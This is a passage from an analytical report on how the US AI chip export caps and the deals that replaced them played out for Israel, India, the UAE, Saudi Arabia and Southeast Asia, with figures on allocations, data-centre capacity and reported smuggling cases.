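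The Israel Innovation Authority, the government agency that funds industrial research, planned a national supercomputer with 1,000 processors for universities and companies. If these were H100s, a single buyer could have imported them all in one year without a licence. The limits would also have allowed a much larger machine. Ziv Katzir, who heads a national research infrastructure forum, told the Knesset session that Israel needed computers in the world's top 50, not the top 10. Switzerland's Alps, which was in the top 10 at the time, has fewer than 11,000 Grace Hopper chips.

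American cloud companies could place only 7% of their computing power in any one second-tier country, so the more serious commercial risk was that they would build elsewhere. Globes expected the limit to reduce their interest in Israeli data centres, and reported that government ministries feared Israeli founders would start new AI companies abroad. Sheinfeld Engineering, a local firm that wanted to build an AI server farm, would have had to compete for Israel's allocation or seek approved status.

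The rule led the Defence Ministry to start buying chips early. Lieutenant Colonel Elad Dvir, the head of its AI branch, told the Knesset about the early purchases and said that Israel was gradually losing its security independence. CTech's *Israel's defense AI ambitions caught in the crossfire of U.S. chip policy* adds that these included purchases planned for 2026. The army was using AI to compare satellite images, analyse intercepted communications and choose targets in Gaza.

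Buying early would have had a limited benefit. BIS counted exports against each country's allocation from 1 January 2025, so chips delivered that spring would still have used up quota. But the ministry could avoid the paperwork, in particular having to tell Washington what the processors were for. That may have mattered more to an army at war than the quota did. Sobelman warned that strikes on militants might fail because computers were too slow. A limit of 50,000 chips was unlikely to cause this unless BIS also delayed or refused military licences, which a country below its cap had little reason to expect.

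The assessment in Axios seems about right: the immediate damage was mostly to Israel's reputation, and the harm to industry might come later.

### India works through its security advisers

India had more reason to feel misled. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, was in New Delhi on 6 January 2025, a week before BIS released the rule. According to the White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting* (2025), he and his counterpart, Ajit Doval, reviewed the Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technologies (iCET), which the two governments had launched in 2022 and which covered AI and semiconductors.

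Ten days after that meeting, the commerce and IT ministries were still "evaluating the impact" of the rule, according to unnamed officials cited in The Week's *India evaluating impact of proposed US restriction on AI chip export Sources* (2025). The foreign ministry seems to have made no public protest. Outlook Business' *Will American Curbs on AI Chip Exports Hurt India's AI Mission?* reports that the IT ministry passed its concerns to Doval's office, and that an official told the Economic Times India would raise them through iCET, though they were "not an immediate crisis". Abhishek Singh, the civil servant in charge of the government's AI programme, was more open, confirming to Grover in *In talks with the US for easing of AI chip curbs* that India was in talks with Washington to ease the limits.

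The new administration gave India a better opening. When Prime Minister Narendra Modi visited the White House on 13 February, he and Trump replaced iCET with a new initiative, TRUST, and promised a "roadmap" for building American-made AI infrastructure in India. A cap on the chips for that infrastructure conflicted with this promise. On 10 April, officials from both countries discussed the problem with companies, lawyers and researchers at a meeting summarised in Chaudhuri and Mohanty's *The India-U.S. TRUST Initiative* (2025). The participants agreed that Washington had good reasons to worry about smuggling and about advanced model training moving to hostile countries. They wanted it to revise the caps according to a country's population, AI use and friendliness to the United States, and to simplify the paperwork. After Vice President JD Vance visited India later that month, unnamed insiders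 spoke of new negotiations, according to The Mainstream's *India is exploring talks with the US to ease the Biden-era cap* (2025).

These requests were more modest than Poland's. So far as the public record shows, India's negotiators wanted a higher chip cap and less paperwork, and the population test would have given them both without formally moving India to a higher tier. The test would also have let a populous but unfriendly country claim a high cap, which is presumably why the participants added friendliness to the list of criteria.

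Indian companies' reactions depended on what they sold. The India Electronics and Semiconductor Association, whose members make hardware, expected little short-term effect but worried about licences for large projects. The association's president, Ashok Chandak, said the industry had made a formal representation to the IT ministry, India Seatrade News reports. In Digital Terminal's *Navigating AI Export Controls*, Ajai Chowdhry, a founder of the computer company HCL, said the rule brought back "the old licensing regime to haunt us". He meant the permits that Indian companies needed for almost everything, including imported computers, until the 1990s.

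Nasscom, the association of India's much larger software and services industry, apparently took no public position on the rule. Nasscom's *Public Policy Monthly Mailer, February 2025* (2025) covers tax, data protection and electricity for data centres but does not mention the rule, nor do the issues for March, April and May. The omission is striking because in April the association set up a group for data centre operators, whose members include Amazon and Google, to lobby on power, telecoms and tax. It may have raised chips privately. But most of its members rent computing power rather than buy chips, and the rule did not stop them from using cloud services in other countries.

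### When would India have reached the cap?

The IndiaAI Mission, the government programme that Singh ran, had a budget of about $1.25 billion over five years, some 40% of it for computing. It supports private data centre operators that rent GPUs (graphics processing units, such as the H100) to Indian researchers and start-ups. The original plan was for at least 10,000 GPUs. Early in 2025, *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000* (2025), by the Takshashila Institution, a think tank in Bengaluru, put the number at 10,000 to 18,000. A year later the mission had secured roughly 38,000, according to Business Today's *Geopolitics of GPUs* (2026).

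Private plans were on another scale. Reliance Industries, India's largest private company, was planning a one-gigawatt AI data centre with Nvidia at Jamnagar in Gujarat. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, so with cooling and other equipment a data centre needs around 1.4 kilowatts per chip:

1,000,000 kW ÷ 1.4 kW ≈ 714,000 H100s

By the same arithmetic, India's whole allocation would have filled a data centre of 70 megawatts, or 7% of Jamnagar.

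| Demand | H100s | Share of India's allocation |
|---|---|---|
| IndiaAI Mission, original plan | 10,000 | 20% |
| IndiaAI Mission, upper estimate in early 2025 | 18,000 | 36% |
| IndiaAI Mission, February 2026 | 38,000 | 76% |
| Jamnagar, first 70 megawatts | 50,000 | 100% |
| Jamnagar, complete | 714,000 | about 1,430% |

The table counts all of the mission's GPUs as H100s delivered after the count began, which somewhat overstates the mission's share because its stock is mixed. On that assumption, the mission added about 20,000 chips in a year. At that rate, it would have reached the 50,000-chip cap around September 2026 even without private demand. If private operators had bought another 12,000 chips on ordinary licences, India would have reached it by February 2026. Either way, India would probably have used up its allowance more than a year before the three-year period ended.

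India had several ways to delay this. The mission buys through approved operators, each of which could have imported about 1,700 H100s a year outside the allocation. Ten operators using that exception in full would have imported 17,000 a year, most of what the mission needed. The exception would have helped less if one or two large operators supplied most of the chips. Alternatively, India could have given the US government the security assurances that doubled the allocation to 100,000, enough for the mission until well after 2027.

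Neither method would have helped much with Jamnagar. Reliance would have needed to become a national validated end user, with its own ceiling. Chandak gave the ceilings for the three years as 100,000, 270,000 and 320,000 chips. The last figure is about three times the size of Colossus, the 100,000-chip cluster at Elon Musk's xAI that Takshashila Institution used for comparison, but it would have filled only about 450 megawatts. Reliance could have built nearly half of Jamnagar by the end of 2027, which might have been all it could manage by then anyway. On the stricter reading of the rule, it could have had approved status only if the two governments reached an arrangement first.

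An executive from an American chip company told the April meeting that India would soon pass the cap, partly because demand was moving to newer chips, for which the limit was about 17,000. Those 17,000 would have supplied as much computing power as 50,000 H100s, so the lower number was less restrictive than it sounds. His other reason, the 7% limit on American cloud companies, was stronger. Several of them already had large operations in India, and the limit would have affected them whatever New Delhi offered.

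Much of the press in both countries, including Outlook Business, The Mainstream and Globes, wrongly called the 50,000-chip cap an annual limit, which made it look three times as generous as it was. The mistake may be one reason why Indian commentators worried about the government programme's 10,000 chips, which were safe, and said less about the private data centres that were at risk.

### Why neither was in the first tier

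BIS did not say whether Israel and India had failed its test on diversion, its test on AI ecosystems, or both, so the explanations come from outside the agency.

Membership of the international export-control groups cannot have determined a country's tier. The main group for technology with both civilian and military uses is the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 states coordinate their control lists. India joined in 2017 but was in the second tier, while Taiwan was in the first without being a member. Israel is not a member either, though it follows the Wassenaar lists.

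Israeli press reports suggested that Israel missed the first tier because it had not finished talks with the United States on protecting technology from China. Globes reported that Washington began asking Israel in 2021 for rules to stop such leaks, as part of a project called Trusted Technologies. Farkash Hacohen started the process as science minister, but the government fell before it could sign an agreement, and the next one did not treat the matter as urgent. Sobelman told CTech that finishing the talks was the key to joining the first tier, and a source close to the defence establishment said Chinese-built infrastructure in Israel was a long-standing source of friction. Under Biden, Commerce had also blacklisted two Israeli spyware companies, NSO and Candiru, though that concerned Israel's own exports, not chips.

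This theory fits what the Economy Ministry said about new legislation, and it gives Washington a reasonable motive. Globes also reported a belief that the excluded European countries had the same gap in their laws. That is much less convincing, because the EU's regulation on dual-use exports applies in Austria just as it does in Germany. Farkash Hacohen also had an interest in the theory, since it made her own unfinished project the remedy. Israel's talks with Washington in 2024 had led to a joint declaration on AI, but, as Dvir told the Knesset, the declaration did nothing to prevent the rule.

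Israel had a very good case on the ecosystem test. American companies designed some of the restricted chips there, and the US and Israeli armed forces work together closely. Israel is also too small to become a rival location for the largest training clusters. Whether its exclusion was justified therefore depends almost entirely on how much weight one gives to the missing law.

The usual explanation for India's cap is Russia. Hsiao, in *India faces AI chip hurdle as US export controls test tech ties*, links the cap to India's enduring ties with Moscow, and Just Security's *U.S. Export Control Unpredictability Is Testing the Limits of U.S.-India Tech Cooperation* attributes it to a fear that American technology would reach adversaries. India's own export controls were also less mature. According to Carnegie Endowment (2026), which judges the system robust but short of institutional experience,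 New Delhi created a specific export-licensing category for emerging technologies such as advanced semiconductors only in October 2025. In January 2025, an American official could therefore reasonably have been unsure how Indian law would treat a shipment of H100s to Russia.

The best argument for India is that the Commerce Department had already trusted it with sensitive technology. In 2018, during Trump's first term, the department gave India licence-free access to a wide range of military and dual-use goods. If India could keep those goods from Russia, there is no obvious reason it could not do the same with AI chips. Its rivalry with China also gave it strong reasons to keep the chips from Beijing. India's AI sector ranked seventh in the world in 2023 and third in 2025, according to a Stanford ranking cited by Business Today.

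However, that strength may have counted against India. BIS wanted to stop the training of the most advanced models from moving abroad, and India was one of the few second-tier countries that could plan a gigawatt data centre. It was also a partner that had always refused to become an ally. No American official gave this as the reason, but it explains India's place in the second tier better than smuggling does. The Carnegie Endowment found that by 2026 some in Washington had begun to worry openly that India could become a strategic risk like China.

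### From the withdrawal to late 2026

Both countries got what they wanted in May 2025, when the administration dropped the tiers without requiring either to meet any conditions. Israel's finance minister, Bezalel Smotrich, praised the chip policy change, Israel National News reports. Indian cloud companies were relieved, but some industry leaders concluded that India should rely less on foreign technology, according to India Business & Trade's *US drops AI chip export rule, easing pressure on Indian cloud firms*. CTech's *Trump considers AI chip policy shift that could loosen limits on Israel* relays a Reuters account, which warned that without tiers, Washington could use chips more freely as a bargaining tool in trade talks.

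India soon had trade problems much larger than the cap. The United States imposed 50% tariffs on Indian goods in 2025, and relations suffered badly. An interim trade agreement in February 2026 provided for more trade in GPUs. Business Today described the agreement as a reassurance that did not change the export rules.

In the same month, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure supplies of chips, critical minerals and AI technology without depending on China. Israel had taken part in the group's first summit in December 2025. Officials described the group as a pact for economic and military security. It did not use the tiers or address Poland's earlier complaint about ranking countries.

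At the second summit, in June 2026, S. Krishnan, the senior official in India's IT ministry, said the Americans had assured him that they would not cut off access to technology once they had provided it. Deccan Chronicle's *US Assures India AI Access Won't Be Cut Off* cites only Krishnan for this. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend two of its models the same month, so he had good reason to seek the assurance, though also some reason to doubt it. Krishnan also pressed for more diverse supply chains at the Washington talks, according to South Asian Herald (2026).

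How well Indian buyers were doing by then is disputed. Just Security argued that officials were deciding licences case by case, without published criteria, in an agency that had lost a fifth of its staff. Approvals that once took weeks were taking months, and Indian defence companies had begun to write software that did not depend on American chips. These delays are a problem for defence cooperation, but they probably mattered less for ordinary data centres, because India had needed no licence for AI chips before the rule and BIS was no longer enforcing the requirement it had introduced. The IndiaAI Mission's growth to 38,000 GPUs also suggests that chips were reaching India.

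By July 2026 Indian buyers faced a different kind of check, a list of approved customers that Nvidia had reportedly drawn up for parts of Asia to stop smuggling to China. Singal (2026), in *New rules of AI chip access*, found that analysts expected slower purchases and more paperwork in India, especially for start-ups, but no shortage. The list was aimed mainly at Singapore, Malaysia and Japan, a former first-tier country.

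Israel, meanwhile, had settled on ambitions that the old cap would hardly have limited. The Israel Innovation Authority's *AI Strategy 2026* (2026) concedes large models and infrastructure to the United States and proposes that Israel specialise in areas where speed and innovation matter more than size. It also calls for turning Israel from a member of alliances into a critical supplier to them, which would give Washington a practical reason not to put Israel in a lower category again.

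## The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia wanted far more chips than the caps allowed, but neither government seems to have protested in public. Both were used to needing American licences, and both could offer Washington much more money than Poland or Israel could. They promised to invest in the United States, accepted security conditions and dealt directly with the new administration. By July 2026 the UAE had in most respects better terms than the rule had offered any second-tier country, while Saudi Arabia still needed licences.

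### Chinese ties and the Microsoft deal

When BIS began requiring licences for AI chips going to the Gulf monarchies in 2023, it feared that Chinese buyers would obtain them through intermediaries. There were grounds for this fear in the UAE, where Huawei and Alibaba Cloud operated and China was the largest trading partner. According to KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, a source told Reuters in February 2025 that organised smugglers were moving AI chips to China from several countries, including the UAE.

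American officials were especially wary of G42, a state-backed AI company in Abu Dhabi that had used Chinese hardware and held Chinese investments. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to invest $1.5 billion in G42, in a partnership that included data centres in the UAE. G42 agreed to divest from Huawei to make the deal possible (Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein, 2025, *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips*). Some Pentagon officials still doubted that G42 would separate from China completely.

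The deal was an early version of what followed in 2025, with an Emirati company giving up Chinese suppliers in return for American technology. The Carnegie Endowment notes that the Biden administration spent months helping to broker it but failed to reach a broader agreement with the UAE government. The wait for licences frustrated Microsoft and the Emiratis.

The January 2025 rule would have made it easier for some Gulf buyers to get chips. A Saudi university, for example, could have used the exception for small orders. The caps threatened only the largest projects, but the two governments cared most about those.

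### Why 50,000 chips was so few

One country's whole allocation of chips would have drawn about 70 megawatts in a data centre, at the 1.4 kilowatts per H100 used above for India. In May 2025 the UAE announced a 5-gigawatt campus. Humain, a new Saudi state company, announced up to 500 megawatts of Nvidia-powered data centres over five years, according to Economy Middle East.

| Plan announced in May 2025 | Capacity | Equivalent in H100s | Country allocations |
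|---|---|---|---|
| UAE campus, planned for 2026 | 200 MW | 143,000 | 3 |
| Humain's Nvidia data centres | 500 MW | 357,000 | 7 |
| UAE campus, first phase | 1 GW | 714,000 | 14 |
| UAE campus, complete | 5 GW | 3,570,000 | 71 |

The table understates the gap, because newer chips deliver more computing power from the same electricity. But the two countries announced these plans as the caps were disappearing, and may have had smaller plans in January. American companies would also have run much of the UAE campus, and companies with universal validated end user status did not draw on the country allocation.

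The Gulf states' plans were so large because they were mostly meant to serve customers abroad. The UAE campus was to serve customers within 3,200 kilometres of the country, or nearly half the world's population, according to the US Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). BIS gave every country the same allocation, which was generous for a small country's own needs but too small to supply a whole region. Poland could work within the cap for years, but the UAE would have had to give up its plan or find a way around the limit.

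### Quiet diplomacy, January to May 2025

There is little public record of how the Gulf states responded to the rule. A source familiar with the UAE's AI ambitions told The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, that the American industry's criticism "speaks for itself", as Combs reported in *Microsoft urges Trump to loosen AI chip restrictions*. The US-UAE Business Council, which promotes trade between the two countries, encouraged its members to send comments to the Trump administration, though the comments were for the administration's planned AI strategy. Microsoft publicly argued the UAE's case, naming it among the partners subject to the caps in Semafor's *Microsoft calls US chip curbs a 'strategic misstep' in global AI race* (2025).

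Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, travelled to Washington in March, partly to press for easier access to Nvidia chips. During his visit the UAE pledged to spend $1.4 trillion on American technology, energy and infrastructure. Hawkins and her co-authors report that the pledge helped its case for easier access. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, then spent several days in the UAE before President Trump's visit in May and met Sheikh Tahnoon there.

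The pledge was for $140 billion a year over ten years, or roughly a quarter of the UAE's annual economic output. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of that would be new money, but the pledge could be useful in a negotiation even if the money was never spent.

Saudi Arabia's diplomacy is harder to reconstruct. According to Fortune (2025), Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman promised Trump $600 billion of investment in a January phone call, and Trump then asked for another $400 billion. There seems to be no public evidence that they discussed chips in that call, or that the Saudi government asked for any change to the rule before May.

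The two governments never explained their silence, but it made sense. A public complaint would have invited questions about Huawei and smuggling, and neither country had an alliance treaty with the United States to appeal to. President Trump, who liked large investment announcements, was also more likely to respond to a private offer.

### The agreements of May 2025

Trump arrived in Riyadh on 13 May, the day BIS announced it would drop the rule. The crown prince had launched Humain the day before. The chief executives of Nvidia, AMD and OpenAI were in Riyadh for the investment forum.

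Nvidia agreed to supply Humain with 18,000 of its Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, as a first batch. A month earlier, an American chip executive discussing India had estimated a country's allocation at about 17,000 newer chips. By that estimate, the first batch alone would have used up Saudi Arabia's allocation to the end of 2027. AMD announced a $10 billion collaboration with Humain, and the Saudi company DataVolt said it would invest $20 billion in American data centres and energy infrastructure, according to Tech Monitor. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic $600 Billion Investment Commitment* (2025) presented these as the first deals under the Saudi pledge.

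The agreement with the UAE, announced in Abu Dhabi on 15 May, was much larger. G42 would build the 5-gigawatt campus, the biggest outside the United States, starting with 1 gigawatt. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said American companies would operate the data centres and sell cloud services from them. The Commerce Department said the computing power was reserved for the large American cloud companies and other approved providers, and that the two governments would tighten checks on who used it. In return, the UAE promised to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as its own, and to bring its security regulations closer to American ones.

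Neither the White House nor the Commerce Department said how many chips the UAE would get. The widely quoted figure of 500,000 a year came from unnamed sources describing a draft. Freifeld reported in *US close to letting UAE import millions of Nvidia AI chips* that the draft would give a fifth of the chips, or 100,000 a year, to G42 and the rest to American companies such as Microsoft and Oracle. The arrangement was to last until at least 2027 and possibly until 2030. A source told The National (2025) only that approved Emirati organisations would have "access to the chips they need".

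Two weeks later, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (2025) gave more detail on security. Al Otaiba, the UAE's ambassador in Washington, described a "Regulated Technology Environment", a set of physical and cybersecurity requirements for approved Emirati buyers. Independent assessors would check compliance, with regular audits and oversight by both governments. These terms were close to what the rule had required of national validated end users. The Emiratis seem to have objected much less to inspections than to a limit on quantity.

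### Licences and deliveries

The agreements did not authorise any chip shipments, because BIS was still enforcing the 2023 licence requirement for the Gulf. The first Nvidia licences under the UAE deal came in October 2025, after the UAE committed to a matching investment. They covered several billion dollars' worth of chips according to TechInformed, but tens of billions according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*. Both outlets were relaying Bloomberg's reporting. All the chips were for American operators, and none were for G42.

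G42 and Humain got their own approvals on 19 November 2025. The US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allowed each company to buy computing power equal to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips if it met security and reporting requirements. The approvals followed the Saudi crown prince's visit to Washington, during which the US and Saudi governments reached further agreements on investment and defence. Al Otaiba called the decision another milestone in a trusted partnership, according to The National's *US approves export of Nvidia AI chips to UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2025). G42 said the approval meant moving "from planning into execution", according to Varma's *G42 gets US approval for advanced AI chip exports*.

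In July 2026 the UAE gained much easier access to AI chips than Saudi Arabia had. With the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), BIS moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, a group of favoured trading partners that India had joined in 2018. UAE government agencies, G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42 could then receive AI chips without a licence or any numerical limit. So could eight American companies operating in the country: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

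In *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), BIS justified easing the controls by citing the UAE's status as a major defence partner and its support for Operation Epic Fury, the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February 2026. The UAE also reaffirmed its promise of matching investment.

The new status had unusual limits. Other Emirati companies still needed a licence, as did state-owned corporations that BIS had not approved by name. G42's and Core42's approvals expire on 6 April 2027, and the two companies must apply again if they have not "become U.S. companies" by then. BIS did not explain in the rule what becoming a U.S. company would involve.

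BIS also wrote that it intended to look favourably on chip exports involving MGX, a state-backed investment firm in Abu Dhabi. MGX had paid for a $2 billion stake in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with a digital currency issued by a company linked to Trump's family. Senator Elizabeth Warren condemned the decision and called on Lutnick to testify, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Her call for testimony was reasonable because BIS gave no security reason for singling MGX out, though the payment does not prove that MGX bought favourable treatment.

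Talal Al Kaissi, Core42's chief executive, argued that the UAE's new export status would strengthen AI security and called some of the commentary inaccurate (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

Saudi Arabia got no similar upgrade, but chips have arrived there. By the end of August 2026, AMD processors were running in the kingdom and serving Humain's customers, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that in October Humain announced up to 84 megawatts of additional Nvidia capacity, including 50 megawatts for an unnamed American customer. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) puts this at about 27,000 chips, to be installed from the last quarter of 2026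 into 2027. The full 84 megawatts is about a sixth of the 500 megawatts announced in May 2025.

By then Humain also needed electricity. In November 2026 it borrowed up to $667 million from the Saudi National Infrastructure Fund. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) reports that $293 million of this was for chips drawing about 25 megawatts and $373 million was for substations and power lines that could eventually supply 1 gigawatt. Even with unlimited export licences, Humain could not have built its data centres much faster than the grid could connect them.

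Deliveries to the UAE are harder to count. Neither government seems to publish shipment figures, so it is unclear how much of the 200 megawatts planned for 2026 is running.

### Are large clusters in the Gulf a risk?

Sacks argued that China was quickly catching up and that the country with the fastest-growing network of partners would win. On this view, an American-run campus in Abu Dhabi spreads American technology through the region while the UAE pays for it, and the matching investment adds capacity in the United States. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that the UAE could keep its trade with China while adopting American standards for chips and cloud services. In *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (2026), he calls the administration's approach "Compute Diplomacy".

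The matching promise has two weaknesses. Emirati money might pay for American data centres that someone else would have financed, because American cloud companies were already building at home as fast as they could. The promise also sets no ceiling on the computing power the UAE can host, as long as it finances an equal amount in the United States.

Electricity is a better argument for building in the Gulf. The Carnegie Endowment expected the United States to struggle to supply enough power for the AI industry's plans, which is a good reason to build abroad. But its examples of places with plenty of power were Australia, Canada and Norway, all first-tier allies. The Gulf had to offer something more, and its governments' willingness to pay was probably the main attraction.

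Critics worried most about China. John Moolenaar, the senior Republican on the House committee on China, demanded "verifiable guardrails" before any more agreements with G42. Someone could smuggle the chips out of the country, or a Chinese company could rent them over the internet.

Smuggling seems the smaller danger at a large campus. Thousands of processors would be hard to remove unnoticed from a guarded site run by an American company, with auditors counting them. A small trading firm could hide a shipment much more easily. The reports of smuggling through the UAE are therefore more a reason to check ordinary Emirati buyers than to refuse the campus. BIS kept the licence requirement for those buyers in July 2026.

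Renting was a real gap. Hawkins and her colleagues noted in May 2025 that nobody knew whether the administration would stop Chinese companies from training models in Emirati data centres. BIS did not settle the matter in a general regulation until November 2026. It now requires a licence for chips when the seller knows that a data centre will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP, as Morrison Foerster explains. In H100s that is

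12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 760

or about a thousandth of what the first gigawatt of the UAE campus could hold. G42 does not escape this requirement, because BIS had written in July that its approval would not override controls on how buyers use chips. The weak point is knowledge. A Chinese customer can rent through a company registered elsewhere, so the control depends on how well operators check who their customers are.

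Audits address less effectively the objection that the Gulf could gain control of a strategic industry. The Carnegie Endowment warned that overly generous deals would move that industry to countries that do not share American interests or values, and some US officials were uneasy about the Gulf states' human rights records. An American company may run the servers, but the host government controls the land, the power supply and the police. If relations worsened, Washington could block new chip shipments but could not easily recover the chips already there.

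Al Otaiba answered that the UAE already operates some of the most sophisticated American weapons and has a civilian nuclear programme under strict safeguards. This is reasonable evidence of trust, and the UAE's help during the Iran war strengthens it. However, fighter jets need American spare parts and software to keep flying, which gives Washington continuing influence over their owners. Chips need less support and become obsolete within a few years, so the UAE's main reason to behave well is that it wants to buy the next generation. The war also showed that the campus would be in a dangerous location, across the Gulf from Iran.

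The safeguards deal fairly well with smuggling and, since November 2026, partly with renting, but they do little about dependence on the host. That risk would be tolerable for the first 200 megawatts but much more serious at 5 gigawatts, when American companies might not have the spare capacity to replace the campus.

### Was bargaining better than the rule?

Hawkins and her co-authors report that the draft deal would have let G42 buy computing power equal to 1 million to 1.5 million H100s, around four times what the rule would have allowed. This comparison is valid only if G42 would have become a national validated end user, with a ceiling of about 320,000 H100s by 2027. Otherwise, it would have had to share the country allocation. On the stricter reading of the rule, approval also depended on an arrangement between the US and UAE governments, which had failed to reach a broader agreement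 under Biden.

The draft's figures also allow an estimate of what G42 actually received. If 300,000 chips over three years equalled 1 million to 1.5 million H100s, each chip was equivalent to between 3.3 and 5 H100s. At that rate, the 35,000 GB300s approved in November 2025 were equivalent to between 117,000 and 175,000 H100s. The lower figure is more likely because the draft would have included faster chips in later years.

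This was slightly more than the 100,000 an approved company could have held at the end of 2025, and well below the 2026 ceiling of 270,000. Judging by the approvals made public, G42 therefore gained little in quantity over the rule's best case until July 2026, when BIS lifted the numerical limit. If G42 would otherwise have received a share of the country allocation, it gained a great deal well before then.

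The American companies gained more. In the draft they were to install 400,000 chips a year in the UAE, or 1.2 million in three years. Under the rule, each could have kept at most 7% of its computing power there:

1,200,000 ÷ 0.07 ≈ 17 million

Together, they would have needed about 17 million equally powerful chips worldwide to stay within the 7% limit. That limit was therefore a greater obstacle to the UAE campus than the better-known cap of 50,000 chips.

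| Buyer | AI Diffusion Rule | UAE in late 2026 | Saudi Arabia in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading national company | Part of 50,000 H100s, or up to 320,000 by 2027 if approved | No licence or numerical limit until April 2027 | 35,000 GB300s approved in 2025; licence needed for more |
| Large American companies | At most 7% of their computing power in one country | No licence for eight named companies | Licence needed |
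| Small local buyers | About 1,700 H100s a year without a licence | Licence needed unless approved | Licence needed |

Small buyers in both countries ended up worse off than they would have been under the rule, because they lost an exception that would have let most of them buy without a licence. They also had no trillion-dollar pledge to offer in negotiating a new exception.

The United States got investment promises that the rule had not required, along with closer security cooperation. It is less clear whether Washington used its leverage well. The Carnegie Endowment had recommended that, in exchange for chips, the United States demand that Gulf states stop investing in China's AI and semiconductor industries, but neither government's public summary of the UAE deal mentions such a commitment.

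The main drawback of bargaining for the two Gulf governments was uncertainty. The rule would have given Saudi Arabia and the UAE identical treatment and published ceilings until at least 2027. Under the new arrangements, their access to chips depends on relations with the administration in power. G42 has until 6 April 2027 to become a US company or ask for permission again.

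## Malaysia, Singapore and their neighbours

The governments of Southeast Asia had less to offer Washington than the Gulf states, and they fared worse after the caps were dropped. BIS put Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand in the second tier in January 2025. It dropped the rule that May, and for the next eighteen months most buyers in the four countries could import any number of AI chips without an American licence. In November 2026 BIS named the same four countries, plus Brazil, as places with an unusually high risk of diversion, and began requiring licences for advanced chips sent there.

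### Why the data centres went to Johor

Singapore was the region's first data-centre hub. It has undersea cables, banks and a trusted legal system, but very little land, and it imports nearly all its fuel. In 2019 the government stopped approving new data centres because they used so much electricity, and it did not allow any more until 2022, when it approved a few. By 2024 the city had about 1.4 gigawatts of capacity. Developers who could not build there went to Johor, the Malaysian state across a one-kilometre causeway, where land and power were cheaper.

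DC Byte, a market research firm, put Johor's data centre capacity at around 1.6 gigawatts in 2024, most of it planned or under construction. Malaysia as a whole has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021 and has 117 approved projects, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Google's project alone is worth $15 billion.

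The caps were small compared with these figures. Malaysia's allocation of 50,000 H100s would have cost about €1.5 billion at the price used above for Poland and used 70 megawatts, less than 5% of Johor's planned capacity. This comparison exaggerates the shortage, because many of the planned data centres were meant for ordinary cloud services, which need few AI chips. Even so, Malaysia would probably have reached its cap sooner than most second-tier countries.

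Chinese customers added to the demand. Since October 2022 they had needed a licence to import the best American chips, but they could rent them abroad. Data centres in the region could legally supply computing power to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent until November 2026, according to Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*.

### Billing, smuggling and renting

American suspicion of Singapore began with Nvidia's accounts. *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026) reports that figures from 2025 attributed 22% of the company's revenue to Singapore, although only 1% of its chips were used there. If both percentages are shares of the same total, about 95% of the chips billed to Singapore went elsewhere.

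Most of this gap has an innocent explanation. International companies often pay for equipment through a regional office and have it delivered to another country. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that the vast majority of the chips recorded as sales to Singapore never entered the country. The gap is therefore not evidence of smuggling, but it makes smuggling harder to spot, because an invoice to a Singapore address shows little about where a server ended up.

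In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud, accusing them of lying to suppliers about who would use servers that probably contained Nvidia chips. The servers, made by the American companies Dell and Super Micro, were worth about $390 million and went on to Malaysia. Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, so prosecutors based the charges on the alleged lies. K. Shanmugam, the home affairs minister, said at the time that his officials did not know whether Malaysia was the final destination.

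In November 2025, American prosecutors charged four people in Florida with sending Nvidia processors to China through Malaysia and Thailand. According to the indictment, 400 A100s, the generation before the H100, had already reached China. That number is small compared with a country allocation, and the chips would fit in 50 servers.

The largest case concerns Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based data centre company that began as a spin-off from 7Road, a Chinese gaming business. Megaspeed bought billions of dollars of Nvidia chips and built data centres across the region. Since 2024, American officials have been investigating who really owns it and whether it smuggled chips into China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Singapore's police also investigated it over possible false declarations in buying servers, but found insufficient evidence of offences. They gave Alice Huang, a former senior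 executive, a stern warning for knowingly giving them inaccurate information, and the authorities barred her from returning to Singapore.

Chinese engineers could use AI chips without smuggling them by renting servers abroad. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal described engineers who had flown from China to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train an AI model on about 300 rented servers. At eight chips each, those servers would have held about 2,400 chips. The engineers could take the finished model home while the chips stayed in Malaysia.

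| Matter | What is established | What is alleged or disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Billing through Singapore | Most chips billed there went elsewhere | That the gap conceals large-scale smuggling |
| Singapore server case | Servers worth about $390 million went to Malaysia; three men faced fraud charges | That the servers went on to China |
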